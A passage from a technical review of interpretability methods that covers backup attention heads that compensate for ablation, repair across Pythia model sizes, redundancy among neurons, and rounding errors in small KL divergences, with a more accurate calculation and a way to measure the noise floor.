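$$\text{score}(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}})-\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta z_u)\big].$$

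$\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted in both terms by the clean probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and positions. For small changes in the intact model, the variance is about twice the KL divergence. A head that matters equally before and after the removal scores zero, and a head that becomes more important scores above zero. Scoring all 141 remaining heads takes 284 runs per batch of prompts, two for each head plus the clean run and the run without the name movers.

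Gong and colleagues tested the method by checking how well the scores picked out the eight known backups. They report the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen head outside the eight. Random guessing would give an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

| Score | Model it comes from | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
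| Size of ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional Co-Ablation | Both | 0.941 |

An AUC of 0.941 still allows false positives, because there are 133 other heads and only eight backups. Average precision, which puts more weight on the top of the ranking, was 0.557. The best score from the intact model had an average precision of only 0.098.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Replacing the probability-weighted variance with plain squared logit changes still gave an AUC of 0.905. Freezing the normalization raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had made the backups harder to detect rather than creating the signal.

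The result also depends on which heads are removed. The team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40.

To check that the high-scoring heads compensate for the ablation, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held selected heads at their clean outputs, so that those heads couldn't react to the removal. Holding the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, compared with 0.90 for the eight highest-scoring heads and 0.27 for eight random heads (with a spread of 0.37 between runs). This test is more direct than the AUC because it doesn't assume that the published list of backups is complete.

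Someone must first choose which heads to remove before using the method. The evidence for it is also weaker beyond this circuit. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of heads, the score agreed in direction with measured repair in 11, but the average rank agreement was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score therefore seems much better at finding this well-studied set of backups than at predicting repair in general.

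### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are impossible to identify from head-by-head measurements on the intact model. Their proof constructs a backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$, each with activation 1. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let $w$ be the change in logits that the primary heads normally supply. The model's logits are

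$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $z_{\text{base}}$ covers everything else. The irrelevant head doesn't appear in the formula.

| Heads ablated | Logits |
|---|---|
| None | $z_{\text{base}}+w$ |
| Backup only | $z_{\text{base}}+w$ |
| Irrelevant head only | $z_{\text{base}}+w$ |
| Primary heads | $z_{\text{base}}+w$ |
| Primary heads and backup | $z_{\text{base}}$ |
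| Primary heads and irrelevant head | $z_{\text{base}}+w$ |

In the intact model, $q=1$, so the backup's activation is multiplied by zero. Ablating the backup therefore has no effect, and the derivative of the logits with respect to its activation, $(1-q)w$, is also zero. The irrelevant head has the same activation, derivative and ablation effect, so any score based only on these three quantities is the same for both heads. After the primary heads are ablated, ablating the backup removes $w$, while ablating the irrelevant head still has no effect.

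Ablating only the primary heads also leaves the logits unchanged, so the KL divergence in this model would be zero for any ablation that didn't remove both the primary heads and the backup.

The proof leaves open some ways of finding a backup in the intact model, such as examining the weights or measuring how the derivative for $b$ changes as $q$ changes. Real backups may also be easier to detect than this one, since those in GPT-2 small contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the clean run.

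A second result explains what the comparison measures. With a single primary head $s$, the change in the backup's effect is

$$\delta z_{b|s}-\delta z_b=\delta z_{\{b,s\}}-\delta z_b-\delta z_s,$$

which is how far the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Here the separate effects are zero and the joint effect is $w$. With several primary heads, the difference also includes interactions among three or more heads. The method gets their sum without testing every combination, but it can't show which combination is responsible.

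### Accounting for the lost contribution

Repair can come from several sources at once. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a study of why compression harms some models more than others, separate them with the identity

$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

All five terms are in logits, measured on the difference between the right and wrong names in the Mary and John task:

- $H$ is the harm, meaning how far the logit difference falls.
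- $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads no longer make.
- $R$ is the release from copy suppression, which weakens when earlier heads no longer promote the right name.
- $B$ is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
- $N$ is the effect of the final normalization.

The identity follows from the definitions, so the experiments only measure the size of each term. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten heads that retrieve the right name caused 0.97 logits of repair. The release of copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

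Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. Because the same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, they compared the models at an equal loss of 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The 12-billion-parameter model repaired about 0.12, so about 0.38 of the loss reached the output. Someone measuring only the total effect would conclude that these heads hardly matter in the smaller model, even though both models lost the same direct contribution.

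Much of the gap between the 410M and 12B models comes from copy suppression. After an ablation, copy-suppression heads can raise the logit difference by at most the amount they lowered it in the clean run, unless they start to promote the name. That amount was about 1.1 at 410M but only 0.2 at 12B. Reduced suppression offset about 73% of the lost contribution in the smaller model and little more than 10% in the larger one.

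Using new prompts and a larger ablation, the team also prevented some of the responses by holding either the backup heads, or both the backup and copy-suppression heads, at their clean outputs. The table gives the harm, in logits, when every head could respond, and how much each restriction added.

| Model | Lost contribution | Harm, all heads free | Added by holding backups | Added by holding both |
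|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | +0.15 | +0.80 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | +0.10 | +1.04 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | +0.38 | +0.49 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | +0.84 | +1.29 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | +0.11 | +0.34 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | +0.30 | +0.44 |

After the ablation, the logit difference was slightly larger than before in the three smaller models, but in the three larger ones it fell by more than half of the ablated component's contribution. Most of this change with model size happens between 1.4B and 2.8B parameters. With only one trained model at each size, it is hard to tell whether that jump is typical.

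Larger models still have backup components. Holding them at their clean outputs raised the harm from ablation in the 12B model by about 0.30, even though the net response of its attention heads was only 0.07. This may be because the response is spread over many heads, some of whose effects partly cancel. Gupta and colleagues needed 34 heads to cover 90% of the positive response in the 12B model, compared with one in the 1B model, but they haven't tested whether cancellation explains the difference.

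Holding a head also changes what later components receive, so the harm with heads held doesn't measure repair alone. In the 2.8B model, the total harm with both groups held was 1.77 logits, about twice the contribution originally lost.

The pattern also appeared with a milder intervention, in which the team reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M-parameter model to 91% in the 12B model, with some variation in between. A second model family, OPT, showed the same overall trend. These results all come from one task and older models, so they don't establish how much of a lost contribution today's largest models would repair.

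### Redundancy without a reaction

An ablation can also have little effect because many components already carry the same information, so the others don't have to change their behaviour when one is ablated.

Suppose ten neurons each add 0.02 to the logit difference. Removing one lowers it by 0.02, and removing all ten lowers it by 0.2. KL divergence grows with the square of small logit changes, so removing one neuron produces about a hundredth of the KL divergence that removing all ten does. Dividing a feature among many components therefore makes each one look even less important by KL divergence than by logit difference.

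*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar case in a 125-million-parameter model. Some units in its MLP layers compute explicit combinations such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates common function tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. But removing the direction for this distinction from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same length.

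A random direction is a weak control, as Ferrara argues, so this figure probably exaggerates the feature's importance. Even so, the feature clearly affects the loss, and ablating one of its units would not have shown this. Oskin recommends ablating directions instead of single units. The evidence comes from one small model with an unusual design, but the effect is measured in nats, so the result applies directly to loss and divergence scores.

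An experimenter can distinguish redundancy from a reaction to the ablation by repeating the ablation with later components held at their outputs from the unablated run. If those components were compensating, the harm should grow. If they were carrying the same information regardless of the ablation, holding them changes nothing.

Several small groups of neurons can also each change the same answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This often made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one, so that it answered "Simba" instead of "Scar".

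Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The table counts the questions where the full group switched the preference, and those where two subsets with no shared neurons could each switch it.

| Model | Full group switches preference | Two separate subsets each suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's prediction was uncertain. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a clean logit difference below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a difference of 4 or higher. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new questions.

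These interventions inserted activations from another question. They show that different groups of neurons can be sufficient to change an answer, which is weaker than showing that the model keeps its answer when one group is missing. The results also compare only two logits, so two subsets of neurons that both switch which logit is higher could affect the rest of the distribution differently.

### A search that found no backup circuit

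Other components compensate only a little for some ablations. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models choose between a living agent and an inanimate cause. For example, a person such as "engineer" is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", while an inanimate cause such as "storm" is likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". They measured the model's preference as the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

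The team tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In each model, they ranked connections with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, and replaced the top 20 with their values from the matching prompt that favours an inanimate noun. This left 1% to 6% of the original difference between the two prompts. Replacing any of the other sets of 20 connections they tried left at least 58%.

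Punzo and colleagues then looked for a backup circuit by removing the selected connections and running the search again. The best new circuit recovered less than 6% of the difference in any model when they removed only the top 20 connections, and less than 0.05% when they removed the whole original circuit.

The failed search is weak evidence by itself, because gradient-based methods can miss dormant components. In Gong and colleagues' test on intact GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found the known backups with an AUC of only 0.581. The collapse after removing 20 connections is more convincing, because the rest of the network could still respond to the removal but restored almost nothing. In the Mary and John task, by contrast, GPT-2 small kept 89% of its logit difference without its three name movers.

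But the two ablations interrupt the computation at different stages. The name movers act late, and after they are ablated, the information about which name to copy is still available to the backup heads. One of the most important animacy connections carries the token embeddings into the first MLP layer. Cutting it deprives later components of information about the verb, which a backup would probably need too. The replacement values also came from a prompt that points to the opposite answer, so any backup would have received misleading information.

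Punzo and colleagues note that redundancy could still exist but be more spread out, or could show up with a different measure or dataset. One could make a closer comparison with the name movers by ablating only the late MLP layers that write the preference for people or things into the logits, and checking whether other layers then contribute more.

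## Rounding error in divergences close to zero

Ablating a single connection often changes a model's predictions by a KL divergence of less than a millionth of a nat. The true value is positive, but software may report zero, a negative number or infinity. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) audited PyTorch's KL functions and found that such errors are common when two distributions are close.

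### Why small divergences are hard to compute

The KL divergence shrinks with the square of the change in the logits, but the usual formula adds up terms that shrink only in proportion to the change. Suppose an ablation moves probability from "Mary" to "John" as in the earlier four-token example, but a thousand times less. "Mary" falls from 0.70 to 0.6999 and "John" rises from 0.20 to 0.2001. In nats, the terms are

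$$\underbrace{0.000100007}_{\text{Mary}}-\underbrace{0.000099975}_{\text{John}}\approx 0.000000032 .$$

Each term in this sum is about 3,000 times larger than the true divergence of $3.2\times10^{-8}$ nats. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so rounding the four log-probabilities can shift the result by up to $4.5\times10^{-8}$ nats. This error is larger than the divergence itself, so the computed value could be negative or more than twice the true value.

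Modest logit changes can produce divergences this small. Wu and Xu prove that the KL divergence is at most $s^2/8$, where $s$ is the largest logit change minus the smallest. If $s$ is 0.001, the divergence is at most $1.25\times10^{-7}$ nats.

The audit's simplest example uses two exponential distributions. The divergence between them is $r-1-\ln r$, where $r$ is the ratio of their rates. With rates of 1 and 1.0001 (rounded to the nearest 32-bit number), the true value is $5.0013\times10^{-9}$. PyTorch first computes $r-\ln r$, which is about 1.000000005. The next 32-bit number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the result rounds to 1, and subtracting 1 gives exactly 0.

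The 32-bit format can represent $5\times10^{-9}$. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains that 32-bit numbers can be as small as about $10^{-38}$, but anything below about $10^{-7}$ disappears when added to 1. A formula that never adds the small quantity to 1 can keep it.

### Errors in circuit scores

To see how much this matters for ablations, Yang and colleagues scored individual connections with auto-circuit, a software library for finding circuits. They ablated one connection at a time, recorded the library's KL score, and restored the connection before testing the next. They then recomputed each divergence from the same logits in 64-bit arithmetic, which holds about 16 significant digits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or differed from the 64-bit value by more than 10%.

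The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and completing Python documentation. The table covers connections with a positive reference score. For GPT-2 medium, these come from a random 13% sample of the model's 231,877 connections.

| Task and model | Connections | Median reference score (nats) | Wrong in 32-bit | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | $8.8\times10^{-7}$ | 19.3% | 1,449 |
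| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | $8.8\times10^{-8}$ | 45.8% | 3,271 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 29,999 | $3.0\times10^{-8}$ | 58.8% | 4,401 |
| Python documentation, four-layer attention-only model | 1,272 | $1.9\times10^{-4}$ | 2.4% | 0 |

The errors were in the small scores. For IOI on GPT-2 small, at least 97% of scores below $10^{-8}$ were wrong, compared with 73% between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, 9% between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, and none above $10^{-6}$. GPT-2 medium had more wrong scores because its scores were smaller, but two models are too few to establish that this is a general effect of model size.

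These errors hardly affect a search for the most important connections. In every setting, the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were the same with either calculation. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the two calculations led to different decisions about 84 connections at a threshold of $10^{-6}$ nats, and about none at $10^{-4}$. The errors matter more for ranking weak connections or counting how many have no effect.

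Results were much worse in 16-bit arithmetic. On GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the library's top 1,000 connections were also in the top 1,000 by 64-bit divergence, computed from the same 16-bit logits. A more accurate KL calculation raised the overlap to 99.9%.

But that calculation can't undo rounding that happened while the model was running. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the median reference score was $2.1\times10^{-4}$ nats when the model ran in 16-bit arithmetic, about 240 times the 32-bit value. Most of the 16-bit score was therefore noise from the model's arithmetic. On GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the 16-bit and 32-bit reference scores was only 0.39. Yang and colleagues also tried the accurate calculation in ACDC, which cuts connections whose effect on the KL divergence is below a threshold. This did not bring the 16-bit circuits measurably closer to the 32-bit one.

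At even lower precision, rounding can erase a change before it reaches the logits. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ACDC on IOI with 8-bit weights and activations. The ROC-AUC for identifying the known circuit's connections fell from 0.98 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The ROC-AUC recovered to 0.96 when they kept the head under test in 32-bit and used lower precision elsewhere.

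### Errors in the formula and in its inputs

Software usually converts the logits to probabilities or log-probabilities, then passes these to a KL function. Some of the error comes from cancellation inside the function. The rest comes from earlier rounding of its inputs, which no KL function can correct.

Yang and colleagues separated the two by comparing Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with a copy whose weights had been compressed to 8 bits. The true average divergence over 16,384 tokens was 0.00045 nats. They ran the models and the KL functions in 16-bit arithmetic:

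| Calculation | Error in the average | Tokens with a negative value |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's standard function | −19.0% | 30.2% |
| Repaired function, same rounded probabilities | +16.5% | 16.9% |
| Calculation from the logits | 0.0% | 0% |

The repaired function gave the correctly rounded answer for its inputs, but many values were still negative. The KL divergence can't be negative when both sets of probabilities sum to 1. However, rounded probabilities may not sum to exactly 1. If rounding raises every log-probability in the ablated run by $10^{-7}$, the computed divergence falls by $10^{-7}$ nats, no matter how small the true divergence is.

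Raising the precision only inside the KL function can fail, because converting a rounded probability to 64 bits doesn't restore its lost digits. The logits have to be converted before the softmax. The audit also compared different runs of the same Qwen model, with divergences as small as $6\times10^{-11}$ nats. When the whole calculation was in 64-bit, PyTorch's usual functions agreed with the reference to within one part in a million.

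PyTorch users have reported negative values since 2019, and the usual advice is to clamp them (replace them with zero). In the 32-bit experiment on GPT-2 medium, clamping would set 4,401 scores to zero, even though all these connections had a positive reference score. It would also leave about 13,200 wrong positive scores unchanged, and it biases averages upwards because it removes negative errors but not positive ones.

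### Computing the divergence from logits

A more accurate method uses logit differences and sums only nonnegative terms. Let $z$ be the clean logits, $z'$ the ablated logits, and $p$ and $q$ the corresponding probabilities.

1. Convert both sets of logits to 64-bit and compute $q$ from $z'$.
2. Find the token $r$ with the highest ablated logit. For each token $j$, compute $\delta_j=(z_j-z'_j)-(z_r-z'_r)$. This removes any shift common to all logits.
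3. Compute the normalizing term $\Delta=\ln\big(1+\sum_j q_j(e^{\delta_j}-1)\big)$. The library functions `expm1` and `log1p` calculate $e^x-1$ and $\ln(1+x)$ accurately when $x$ is small.
4. Compute $w_j=\delta_j-\Delta$, which equals $\ln(p_j/q_j)$.
5. Add up

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j q_j\big[w_je^{w_j}-(e^{w_j}-1)\big].$$

Since $q_je^{w_j}=p_j$, the sum equals $\sum_j p_jw_j-\sum_j p_j+\sum_j q_j$. The last two sums are both 1 and cancel, which leaves the usual KL divergence. Including their terms in each token's bracket makes the bracket zero when $w_j=0$ and positive otherwise. The terms in the bracket still nearly cancel when $w_j$ is tiny, so the software uses the series $w_j^2/2+w_j^3/3+w_j^4/8+\dots$ instead.

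For the small change from "Mary" to "John", the log-ratios are 0.000143 and −0.000500. "Mary" now contributes $0.7\times10^{-8}$ nats and "John" $2.5\times10^{-8}$. The total is still $3.2\times10^{-8}$, but neither term is larger than the total.

In the audit, this method gave no wrong scores in the 32-bit circuit experiments. On a GPU, it took 3 to 10 times as long as PyTorch's KL function for 32-bit logits. Converting the logits to 64-bit and using the standard functions took 1.2 to 2.6 times as long and is probably accurate enough for most ablation scores.

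Barron and colleagues, who use a closely related calculation to train one model to imitate another, describe a rounding problem that affects the loss. In BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than standard FP16, standard software rounds the top token's log-probability to zero once its probability exceeds about 99.6%. If an ablation lowered that probability from 99.9% to 99.7%, the loss would seem unchanged when that token came next.

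### Infinite values from underflow

The computed KL divergence can become infinite when a token's probability after ablation is too small for the number format and the computer rounds it to zero (underflow). This happens when the token's logit is below the top logit by about 17 in FP16, 104 in FP32 and 745 in FP64.

Underflow caused the infinite values for Pythia-160M that *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reported in June 2026. In the audit's FP16 test on Qwen, about 38% of softmax probabilities underflowed, and one of PyTorch's KL functions returned infinity for 98% of tokens.

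When a probability rounds to zero, the software can avoid an infinite result by computing the log-probability directly from the logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus $\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}$, and it stays finite even when the probability is too small to store. Replacing the zeros with a small constant also removes the infinity, but the result then depends on the constant.

### Measuring the noise floor

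Even an accurate KL calculation can't separate an ablation's effect from differences between runs. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the logits slightly. Yang and colleagues ran the unablated Qwen model on the same text with batch sizes of 1 and 8:

| Number format | KL between the runs (nats) | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|
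| 32-bit | $5.8\times10^{-11}$ | 0% |
| FP16 | $1.8\times10^{-5}$ | 0.29% |
| BF16 | $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | 2.00% |

In BF16, an ablation score of 0.001 nats would be no larger than the effect of changing the batch size.

Repeating a run with identical settings can give a misleading rounding-error floor of zero. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports bit-identical outputs from repeated runs in the same number format. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), repeated runs also matched exactly, but changing the batch size from 1 to 8 moved the scores of answer options by a median of 0.25.

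*How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) found that changing the batch size made almost no difference when the GPU used the same low-level routines. Routines that added numbers in a different order gave a divergence of 0.17 to 0.22 nats per 768-token sequence, or roughly 0.0002 to 0.0003 nats per token.

A practical check therefore looks like this:

1. Run the unablated model twice on the prompts used for the ablation. In the second run, change the batch size and any other setting that differs between the clean and ablated runs. Overwrite the component's output with its own clean value, so that this run also uses the ablation code.
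2. Compute the KL divergence from the two sets of logits, and average it in the same way as the ablation scores.
3. Repeat this with a few different settings and take the largest result as the noise floor.
4. Treat any ablation score at or below the floor as unresolved.

The unablated rerun used to measure the noise floor should have a different batch size from the clean run, even if the clean and ablated runs share every setting. Ablation changes the inputs to later layers, so they round differently, and an identical unablated rerun can't show that noise. When the changes from rounding and ablation are small and independent, their divergences add, so about half of a score at twice the floor could be noise.

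A component may still have an effect when the measured divergence is too small to distinguish from rounding error. If the model ran in a 16-bit format, repeating the ablation in 32-bit may reduce the rounding error enough to measure an effect.
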